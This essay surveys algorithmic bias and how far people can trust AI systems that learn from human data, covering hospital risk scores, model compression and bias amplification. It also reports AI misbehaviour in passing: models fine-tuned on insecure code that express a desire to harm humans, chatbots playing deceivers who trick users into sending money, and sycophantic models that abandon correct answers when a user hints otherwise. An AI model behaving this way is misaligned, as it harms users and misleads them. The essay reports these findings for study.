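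The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

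The algorithm was fair as a forecast of cost, though. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost would understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty in getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

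To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new algorithms on the same patients, changing only the target. The table shows what each one captured among the patients it scored at or above the 97th percentile.

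| Target | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the algorithm flagged. The algorithm became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was closer to the programme's purpose. Unequal access to care had created the disparity in the cost records, but that disparity affected who got a nurse only because someone chose cost as the target.

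### Hooker's argument about rare groups

Even with the data and the target fixed, technical decisions can change whom a model's errors affect. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) criticises the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model "merely reflects existing algorithmic bias in the dataset". Her examples include how long engineers train a model and whether they use differential privacy, a technique that typically adds noise during training so that nobody can recover an individual's record. Models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping training early can make the model less accurate for a small group. The noise that hides individual records can also obscure patterns in a group with few records.

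Some of the evidence comes from compression, which makes models small enough to run on a phone. For *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, then removed 95% of its weights. Accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the share of non-blond men wrongly labelled blond rose by half, from 0.93% to about 1.39%, and among older men it doubled, from 1.12% to about 2.26%. Among women it rose by only 6%. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures, against 14% for blond women.

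These are large relative increases in small numbers. The other type of error, failing to identify blond people as blond, rose more among women (from about 19% to 27%) than among men (from about 63% to 68%). Overall error rose by almost the same proportion for both sexes. The experiment therefore shows that compression can redistribute errors with little change in overall accuracy, but it doesn't show that errors always increase most for the rarer group.

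Research on language models is similarly mixed. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three fairly small models. Overall bias scores could stay stable while stereotyping increased for some groups and decreased for others. But the models lost proportionally more of their knowledge of well-known subjects than of obscure ones, which wouldn't be expected if compression always did the most damage to rare cases. Wu and colleagues also note that some earlier studies found fairer results after moderate compression. A company that compresses a model therefore can't assume that its earlier test results still hold for each group.

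Hooker also concludes that if design affects bias, engineers can reduce harm by changing the design, which may be less work than collecting comprehensive data. *Bias in the Machine?* sets out her two conditions for fixing a problem through data alone, and engineers seldom meet both: they must know beforehand which sensitive attributes matter, and they must have complete and reliable labels for them.

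### What builders cannot choose

Builders can reply that they choose from what people have recorded, which is often very little. Health has no single measure, whereas insurers record every payment. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also the normal choice, and they point out that the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A count of chronic illnesses is also incomplete, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses on file.

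The hospital study also gives some support to LeCun's side. Its researchers write that the remedy was to change the labels in the data they fed the algorithm, and that no new training technique was needed. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that systems for analysing faces also gave better results on darker faces once companies had provided better data. IBM built a new dataset that drew on images from Bollywood films. According to allegations the magazine repeats, Google's contractors offered homeless people with dark skin $5 gift cards for pictures of their faces. Builders are also responsible for how they gather data.

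The reply therefore works against anyone who says that the data doesn't contribute to the bias, but it is a weaker defense for a builder who blames only the data. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* reports interviews in which some developers and entrepreneurs agreed that bias was a problem but said it was unintentional, and concluded that they had no duty to correct it. One developer, who admitted to using biased datasets, said "we're using the data we can get". That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why a team would fail to examine its target or skip testing on the people its data covers poorly.

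### Trusting the organisation

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three algorithms on data from the same patients, doctors and insurers, yet one put almost twice as many Black patients in the highest-risk group as another. A hospital manager choosing between them would need to know what each algorithm predicts, how its errors affect different groups, and what the company does when someone finds a fault. Being told that AI reflects society would not help her choose, because that is true of all three.

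On this view, people should base their trust in an AI system on the organisation that built it and on how that organisation tested it. The tests have to measure what the user cares about. The cost algorithm passed a test on cost, but the manager should ask whether Black and White patients with the same score are equally ill. If the company has never checked this, she has little reason to trust the scores, however accurate they are on average.

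The manufacturer in this case responded well. After hearing from the researchers, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that, at the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. It then worked with them on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is a good reason to trust the company more than one that blames society and leaves its product unchanged. But outsiders found the fault only because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later records. Obermeyer and colleagues say that researchers rarely get such access to commercial algorithms, so most buyers must rely on whatever testing the seller chooses to do and disclose.

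## Two opposed views on whether human origin is a reason for trust

A buyer who can't see a seller's tests still knows that the system learned from people. Some writers think this justifies qualified trust, because the system draws on what many people know, and its owners can look for the prejudices that came with that knowledge and correct them. Others think that knowing the system learned from people misleads buyers. A system trained to predict people may reason and fail quite differently from them, so a buyer who judges it as she would a colleague will be wrong about it.

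### Averaging a hundred interviewers

Suppose 100 interviewers each score the same applicant, a woman. They share a prejudice that lowers women's scores by 5 points. Each score is also off by a random amount, up or down, that depends on the interviewer's mood, the time of day and so on. These random errors are independent of each other and have a standard deviation of 10 points. Statisticians usually measure accuracy by the expected squared error, the average squared distance from the right score. For one interviewer it is

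shared bias² + noise variance = 5² + 10² = 25 + 100 = 125.

Averaging the 100 scores leaves the shared bias as it was. But independent errors tend to cancel, which divides the noise variance by 100:

5² + 10² ÷ 100 = 25 + 1 = 26.

The average is much more accurate than a typical interviewer, and nearly all of its remaining error comes from prejudice. Adding more interviewers would barely help, since the error can't fall below 25.

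If the same interviewers have no bias about men, averaging their scores cuts the error for men from 100 to 1. Everyone gets a more accurate score, but the error for women rises from 1.25 to 26 times the error for men. Averaging also makes the prejudice more consistent. A single interviewer will overrate a woman by luck about 31% of the time, while the average of 100 interviewers' scores will be too high only about once in 3.5 million cases.

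A model that learns from many people is more like their average than like any one of them. Training tends to keep the knowledge and prejudices they share and lose what is peculiar to each person, so a model tends to pick up its strengths and its prejudices together.

Language models can do something close to averaging scores. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in transcripts of online chess games, using only games by players below a certain rating. They gave the models neither a board nor the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at a rating of about 1,500.

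The model managed this only at a very low temperature, with almost no randomness in its choices. At the normal temperature, a model that has learned the players' habits perfectly makes each move as often as they do, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, such a model can't beat the best player it learned from. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most common move, which is in effect a majority vote. If 60% of players find the right move and the rest make various blunders, the most common move is the right one every time.

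The vote helps only when people make different mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, probably because their moves were less varied. When most people make the same mistake, that mistake wins the vote. If 60% of managers would pick a man over an equally good woman, a model that always gives the most common answer will pick the man every time, which makes it more biased than the average manager.

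### A model of one judge

Psychologists found decades ago that a simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgements could make more accurate predictions than the expert. The formula contains no knowledge the expert lacks. It does better because it gives each factor the expert's usual weight every time, while the expert is sometimes tired or distracted.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for generative models. If an expert knows which of four options is right, but deliberately picks it only 80% of the time and picks at random from all four the other 20%, he is right in 85% of cases (80% + 5%). A model trained on his choices learns that the right option is the most common one. At a low enough temperature, it picks that option nearly every time.

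A model of one interviewer could likewise remove the 100 points of noise from her expected squared error of 125 and leave the 25 that comes from bias. This assumes that the noise is only inconsistency. Real interviewers also have consistent quirks, such as a dislike of long CVs. A model of one interviewer would copy these, while averaging many interviewers would mostly remove them. Neither method would remove a prejudice that all the interviewers share. The hiring tool described earlier could therefore judge applicants better than a typical manager while marking women down more consistently.

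### Mullainathan on fixing algorithms

The case for trust then depends on whether someone can find and remove the shared prejudice. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-authored both the résumé experiment and the hospital study described earlier, compared the two in a 2019 New York Times column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*.

Finding bias among recruiters took months. Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand invented applicants, faxed their résumés to employers, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited for calls. Studying the hospital algorithm was more like running it on one patient after another, hundreds of thousands of times. The résumé experiment found bias on average but didn't show that any particular firm was at fault, and Mullainathan thinks training against implicit bias has a modest effect at best. His team soon had a prototype of a fix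 for the algorithm, however, and so did the manufacturer.

Mullainathan also recalls a family photograph taken at Sears soon after he came to Los Angeles from India. The equipment was calibrated for white skin, so the family's faces barely showed. He writes that it is easier to fix such a camera than to fix a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

His argument relies on algorithms being unlike people. Their human origin explains their prejudice, but they are correctable because one can ask them the same question any number of times without arousing suspicion, and because engineers can change them directly.

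He also said that algorithms can reduce discrimination only under "proper regulation", a condition that the column's title leaves out and that he said the United States did not meet. Companies would have to store the data they used to build and test a system, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine it. In an earlier paper with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan were likewise optimistic only if the right safeguards were in place. They added that using an algorithm forces people to be specific about which values they are trading against each other.

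LeCun tweeted his approval, writing "Bias in data can be fixed." That December, Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* reported that others objected. Cathy O'Neil, who audits AI systems, said that citizens have no power to examine algorithms that private companies run for profit. The regulation Mullainathan wanted would do much to address this objection, but without it, the ability to examine an algorithm mainly benefits its owner.

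Regulation of that kind would not address the concern of Abeba Birhane, then at University College Dublin, who asked whether some tools are necessary at all. One of her examples was a system that claimed to determine people's sexuality from photographs of their faces. Such a system would not be worth having even if it were equally accurate for every race. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton raised a related problem, that nobody can predict job performance or reoffending well. Removing bias from systems built to do so would not make their predictions useful.

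Bias in hiring software can be hard to fix even when the software has a sensible purpose. Ray (2019), in *As Algorithms Battle Biases*, interviewed Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who had examined 19 sellers of hiring software. Many such products aim to satisfy the four-fifths rule in American guidelines, under which an employer that selects 10% of the men should select at least 8% of the women. Software can meet this target and still be better at judging men, in which case, Raghavan said, "You might have the best men and a merely random sample of the women." The women hired would then do worse on average, which could confirm the stereotype against them.

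To pick the best women, the software would need to learn from good evidence of who does the job well. The usual evidence is performance reviews, which may also be biased. The hospital researchers were luckier because they could compare the algorithm's scores with patients' later health records. An algorithm is probably easier to fix than a person only when someone has a reasonably trustworthy measure of the right answer.

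Frida Polli, the head of the hiring-software company Pymetrics, made the fair point in reply that most common hiring practices fail the four-fifths rule, so even meeting it would be an improvement. Mullainathan similarly says in *Keeping Algorithms Fair* (Communications of the ACM) that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about human decisions. Marlon Twyman of the University of Southern California doubted that technology could do much better than the biased people it learns from. The interviewer example suggests he was partly right, since a model can be much more accurate than its sources and still keep the prejudice they share.

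### Libraries, prices and chatbots

Another argument for qualified trust is based on comparing AI with older ways of using other people's knowledge, such as libraries and markets. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop this comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They want people to stop thinking of large models primarily as intelligent agents. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the chatbot's drafts.

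AI models and markets both work by summarising. A price gives a buyer the information she needs about a complicated chain of production and leaves out the rest. What it leaves out can matter, as when prices exclude the harm from carbon emissions. Farrell and colleagues say that central banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 crisis by following a few key variables and paying little attention to the housing market. They expect AI models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare ones. Prejudice in such summaries is also an old problem, since bureaucratic categories often contain oppressive assumptions.

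People can rely on encyclopaedias and banks without assuming goodwill, partly because editors check the encyclopaedias and insurance covers the bank deposits. Farrell and colleagues point out that such safeguards took long, deliberate effort and did not always work well. If they are right, how far to trust a chatbot depends a good deal on the safeguards people build around it.

On this view, a model's value comes from human knowledge, but the model should not be compared to a human mind. Farrell and colleagues think that models have no conception of truth and falsity. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on their paper, calls it a "category error" to see such models as early versions of agents with aims of their own. The comparison with a library fits a chatbot that drafts letters better than a system that carries out tasks on its own, because a library doesn't take actions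 such as sending emails.

### Predicting people without resembling them

Some AI safety writers go further and think that the human data gives people a false sense of familiarity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She doesn't have to get drunk to do this, and getting drunk would make her worse at it, because she might lose track of whether she was predicting Alice or Carol.

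People often predict others by imagining themselves in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works because human brains share the same basic structure, which gives each person a template for everyone else. A language model must learn to predict many kinds of people without that template. They conclude that we shouldn't expect it to become much like a person by default. They think even a model trained only on kind words would be giving a performance of kindness.

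*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues that a system can predict a process well without having inner workings that resemble it. For example, a program can predict the tides without working the way the sea does.

This argument shows only that resemblance isn't guaranteed, so a system may still think like the people it predicts. If a pupil always forgets to carry the one when adding, for example, the simplest way to predict his answers may be to add the way he does, mistake included. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* offers another reply, that at one level people are also predictors, of what they will sense next. If so, we can't judge how similar a system's thinking is to ours from the fact that engineers trained it to predict text.

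The evidence is better on the narrower question of whether experience with people is a good guide to these systems. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed how well they thought it would answer another. They collected 18,972 such judgements, covering 79 kinds of task. People generalised in fairly predictable ways, but the models often didn't perform as people expected. After seeing Meta's Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

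Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well eight models would do if people used them only when confident enough of a right answer. When 50% confidence was enough, GPT-4 scored best (0.569, where 1 is perfect). When people required 99%, it scored worst (0.379), because its good answers had made people overconfident about other questions. However, the differences at that level were small, and the best model scored only 0.392. The estimate also used a program to predict people's beliefs instead of testing actual users, and the models are now old.

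Other studies found the same habit. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *Position* (2024) suggests that when a technology is opaque, we understand it through our experience of being human because that is the readiest template, and that AI experts tend to do this too.

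Chatbot design probably adds to this. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) point to the turn-taking and artificial "thinking" delays, which make using a chatbot feel like texting a friend. In January 2026, the notice that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on its screen.

### Role-play and false statements

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest treating a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can talk about it in human terms without being misled by them. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot produces each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally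 well. It never picked an object, although Shanahan and colleagues note that a system with hidden notes could write one down at the start.

They apply this idea to false statements, where the human comparison can easily mislead a user. A person who says something untrue may be mistaken, may be lying, or may just be making things up. Shanahan and colleagues hold that only making things up applies literally to a chatbot, because it has no beliefs or intentions. But it can play a character who is mistaken or dishonest, and a user can tell the cases apart by their behaviour:

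- If the chatbot is making things up, its answer will change a lot when the user regenerates it.
- If it has wrong information, the answer will stay much the same. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions.
- If it is playing a deceiver, its story will depend on the listener. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to one who knows only the age.

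Regenerating an answer is more useful than judging a chatbot by how sincere it sounds, but it won't expose social bias. A prejudice that runs through the training data can recur in each answer, as the wrong World Cup answer did. A recruiter who asks for a ranking of candidates ten times may get the same biased ranking each time and take the agreement as confirmation.

Calling a chatbot's behavior role-play does not make it harmless. Shanahan and colleagues observe that a user tricked into sending real money gains nothing from learning that the chatbot was only role-playing. Their account mainly covers models before fine-tuning, and they say it is unclear how well it applies afterwards.

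Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, take up that question in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from much the same picture as Shanahan but give more trusting advice. They think fine-tuning selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned to simulate in pretraining. In their view, attributing human traits to this character is sensible and helps predict what the chatbot will do, though attributing them to the underlying model may be a mistake.

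Their best evidence is that models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm humans. This is easier to explain if training shifts the model's character towards the sort of person who would sabotage someone's code than if it only teaches a narrow coding habit. The models did not change in this way when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits the first explanation because a programmer writing such code on request doesn't suggest bad character.

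Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they contrast two views of the model. In one, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. In the other, it is like an alien creature that wears the character as a mask for reasons nobody understands. If the second view is right, a user could know the character well and still be badly wrong about what the system would do when the stakes are highest.

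### Where the views conflict

The two views are largely compatible. An AI system can absorb human knowledge and prejudice but process them in an unhuman way. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) describes a study that found roughly this pattern. The models valued competence and integrity in people, as humans do, but applied these standards more rigidly.

The views do conflict over how much error the system adds. Suppose a model learns from the 100 interviewers but also makes mistakes of its own, independent of theirs, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected squared error for a woman is 25 + 1 + 9 = 35, far better than one interviewer's 125. If the standard deviation is 12 points, the expected squared error is 25 + 1 + 144 = 170, and the company would do better to ask one interviewer at random. Learning from more people won't reduce this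 extra error. Pooling is a reason for trust only if the extra error is small, and people who think the resemblance misleads deny that the human data gives any assurance that it is. Its size will differ from one task to another, so neither side can settle it by argument.

They also conflict over whether good performance on one task predicts good performance on another. A recruiter who has seen a colleague write perceptive summaries of CVs can safely assume that the colleague can also add up an applicant's years of experience. The findings of Vafa and colleagues are a reason not to assume this of a chatbot, at least with older models. Marks and colleagues defend a different inference, from how the character behaves in one situation to how it will behave in another. Both could be right, and comparing a chatbot with a person would then be a better guide to its manner and apparent motives than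 to its skills.

Even then, a chatbot's statement that it opposes discrimination deserves less weight than a colleague's. GPT-4 avoided stereotypes when Bai and colleagues asked about them directly, but still favoured the White candidate for the executive post. People can be inconsistent too, but others can ask about a colleague's record, while a chatbot's behaviour may change with the wording of a prompt.

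Mullainathan's method avoids these disputes because a company can run the audit described earlier, changing only the details that suggest gender, without knowing whether the system thinks like a person. But if good results on one task are weak evidence of good results on another, the company can't test the tool on sales jobs and assume it treats engineers fairly. It would have to repeat the test for each kind of job. Algorithms would still be easier to fix than people, but fixing them would take more work than the column implied.

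## Where the bias enters, and when it is copied or amplified

An audit can show the hiring company that its tool marks women down, but not where the skew came from. It might come from the managers' decisions, web text, fine-tuning, or the way the system turns probabilities into choices. Experiments suggest that stereotyped associations between words are about as skewed in a system's output as in its training data. But some other biases appear mainly after fine-tuning, and a system's output can be much more skewed than anything it learned from, so better data is not the only remedy.

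### Hurried and careful decisions

A manager who rushes through 400 CVs in an afternoon may judge applicants less fairly than she would if she had a week to read ten. An algorithm trained on her rushed decisions would then learn more prejudice than she shows when she has time to think.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues, including Mullainathan, tested this idea in *Automating Automaticity* (2023). They asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name gave no information about the film. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a clock that showed only minutes.

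Participants chose about 18% of the films that someone outside their group had recommended. Without time pressure, they were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their group. Under time pressure, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same set of other participants. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the other ranked them about one place higher.

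A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no such effect of haste on choices, so the laboratory evidence is mixed. The team also examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll through without much thought, while People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose more carefully. In interviews with 662 American users, the researchers asked how much they wanted to see each post. News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race too low. On average, posts from same-race friends in the bottom quarter of a user's preferences ranked nearly as high as posts from friends of another race in the second quarter. The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know, and they found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

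The two Facebook algorithms differ in other ways that outsiders can't see, so haste may not explain the whole difference. But if haste matters, builders can choose data from actions that take more thought. A website can record how long someone hovers over a post, whether they "like" it and whether they write a reply, and these take different amounts of thought. The hiring company could likewise train its tool only on decisions that managers had discussed in a meeting, which may reflect better judgement than the same managers' quicker decisions.

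### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A chatbot could pick up a bias at several stages of training. Researchers have closely studied where this happens for cognitive biases, which are common in language models. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight such biases and found that their answers matched the expected error in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

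Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose builders had fine-tuned them on different datasets. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on both datasets and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much the results vary by chance.

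They then measured 32 cognitive biases by asking each question in two versions. In the test for anchoring, which means being swayed by an irrelevant number, the model plays a manager who must decide what percentage of testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In one version, they ask only for this percentage. In the other, they first ask whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If mentioning 74% raises the answer, the model gets a positive score. Scores run from −1 to 1, where zero means the change made no difference and a negative score means the model's answer moved in the opposite direction from people's.

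Each fine-tuned model had 32 scores, which were more similar between models with the same pretraining than between models with the same fine-tuning data. On a common measure of how well labels separate the models into groups, where 1 is perfect separation, labelling them by pretrained model scored 0.104, labelling them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random labels scored 0.014. The groups therefore overlapped a great deal, but when an algorithm sorted the models using their answers to individual scenarios, it split them by pretrained model with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six chatbots that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

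They concluded that pretraining is the main source of cognitive bias. But when they examined three biases before and after the developers' original fine-tuning, the pretrained models showed little or no sign of them.

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring a certain outcome to a better gamble | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
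| Judging valid arguments by whether they are believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments by whether they are believable | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a latent bias, a tendency that pretraining leaves in the model and fine-tuning brings out. They assume this tendency exists and don't measure it directly, but swapping the fine-tuning data gave them some evidence for it. On valid arguments, the direction of the bias depended on the pretrained model, whichever dataset they used. OLMo averaged −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after training on Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10.

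The size of the bias is harder to explain this way. T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments after its builders' fine-tuning, but only 0.10 after the researchers fine-tuned it on a sample of the same data with a method that trains a small set of added weights. Three OLMo models that differed only in their random seed also varied, scoring −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Pretraining therefore seems to make some biases more likely without determining their strength.

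The experiment also can't show that the human text caused the difference, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text. Design can produce a bias on its own, according to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of research on such errors. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, which can make them sensitive to the order of the options in a question, whatever text they learned from. OLMo's negative score on valid arguments is also the reverse of the human error, so it is a poor example of a model reflecting human bias.

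### Newer and larger models

OLMo-7B and T5-11B are small and old by current standards. More recent studies suggest that the answer depends on the kind of bias.

Models pick up stereotypes early in training and mostly keep them. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion weights, using more than 780 versions saved at different points in training. They compared the probabilities each version gave to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in about the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills. The preference changed little afterwards, including during fine-tuning.

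The researchers also counted how often the words in each sentence occurred together in a sample of the pretraining text. The more the text favoured the stereotyped pairing, the more the model tended to favour it. This correlation was absent at the start of training and consistently present after 2,000 steps. This is good evidence for the mirror view, at least for associations between words.

The tendency to give way to a hint, by contrast, appears to grow when a pretrained model is turned into a chatbot. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave multiple-choice questions to five pretrained models and the chatbots built from them. They then added a misleading cue, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", and counted how often a model switched from a right answer to the one the cue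 suggested. The pretrained Llama model did so 11 times and the chatbot version about 5,950 times. The figures for Google's Gemma were 62 and about 5,220. Pretrained models may have had fewer right answers to abandon, but that could hardly explain such large differences.

Alibaba's Qwen was the exception. Its pretrained version gave way 5,580 times, more often than its chatbot. Alibaba had used earlier chatbots to filter Qwen's pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the reason, though they couldn't test it. If they are right, a tendency that one model acquires in fine-tuning can pass to another through its pretraining text.

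Pretraining text contains many stereotypes for a model to imitate but fewer examples of an assistant answering a user's question. Fine-tuning supplies those examples, along with the raters' preferences. A chatbot that gives in to users too easily may therefore still reflect people, but a few raters and engineers rather than the many people who wrote the pretraining text.

What raters or engineers reward also matters in larger models. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) follows two 32-billion-weight models from the Olmo 3 family through each stage of training. One model's preference for harmless options didn't change until it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then it jumped. The other model went through the same stages without developing the preference. The first model's pairs ranked answers in a chat, while the second's ranked the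 quality of reasoning. Since the type of training was the same, the difference probably comes from what the pairs rewarded.

Companies don't usually release the intermediate versions of their commercial models, so outsiders can only compare finished products. *OptimismBench* (2026) measures whether models' forecasts lean towards good or bad outcomes. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards optimism and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards pessimism, although Anthropic made both. On questions about health they scored +6.5 and −10.2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9. The study attributes the gap between Anthropic's models to different fine-tuning, which is plausible, but their pretraining may also differ.

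Fine-tuning can reduce cognitive biases as well. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites research in which intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Both Itzhak and colleagues and Yahia and colleagues recommend tackling bias during pretraining. That seems right for stereotypes, but a company that wants its chatbot to stop agreeing with misleading hints should probably look first at its fine-tuning.

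### How a 60% majority becomes 100%

A system's output can contain more of a bias than its training data does. Bias amplification is the share of some result in the output minus its share in the data. Suppose 60% of the training sentences about an occupation use "she" and 40% use "he", and a new sentence gives no clue which is right. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly may or may not amplify the bias, depending on how it uses them to choose a pronoun.

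| How the system chooses | Share of "she" in the output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in proportion to the probabilities | 60% | 0 points |
| At random, after squaring the probabilities | 69% | +9 points |
| Always the likelier word | 100% | +40 points |

Squaring turns 0.6 into 0.36 and 0.4 into 0.16. These no longer add up to 1, so the system divides each by their total:

0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69.

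A chatbot does exactly this at a temperature of 0.5. Near zero, it nearly always picks the likelier word, as the chess models did with moves. Changing this one setting therefore changes how much the bias is amplified, even if the data and the model's weights stay the same. If the data were split evenly, none of these methods would favour either word.

Engineers have good reason to choose the likelier answer, because it is right more often. If 60% of the true answers are "she", a system that guesses "she" 60% of the time will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always says "she" will be right 60% of the time. For a similar reason, the method behind PULSE, a tool built to sharpen faces, turned most blurred cats into dogs when Jalal and colleagues tried it with an image generator trained mostly on dogs.

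The term "bias amplification" became common after Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied image labelling in *Men Also Like Shopping*. The cook was a woman in 67% of their training pictures of cooking, but their model labelled the cook as a woman 84% of the time, 17 percentage points more. That system is now mainly of historical interest, but any system that settles uncertain cases by favouring the likelier answer can amplify bias in the same way.

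Rankings can have an even stronger effect. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a user has an 18.5% chance of choosing a film if someone from her own group recommends it and a 17.5% chance otherwise. A person watching her choices might never notice the one-percentage-point difference. But if two films are alike in every other respect the algorithm can measure, it will always rank the one recommended by her own group first.

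Something like this probably happened in the second film experiment. The white men's preference for their own group was too small to distinguish from chance, at 0.5 points under time pressure and 0.8 without it. Yet the algorithms trained on their choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher under time pressure and 1.9 places higher without it. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices and leaves out whatever it can't predict, so a small group difference becomes a larger part of what remains. People also tend to read a list from the top, so the ranking can lead them to choose their own group more often than they would from a list in random order.

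### When output becomes data

Those choices may then become training data for the next version. Language models have a similar loop, since AI systems now write part of the text that other models learn from. In the example with squared probabilities, suppose each new model learns only from the previous model's output. Over three rounds, the share of "she" would rise from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, even if no one added any prejudiced text.

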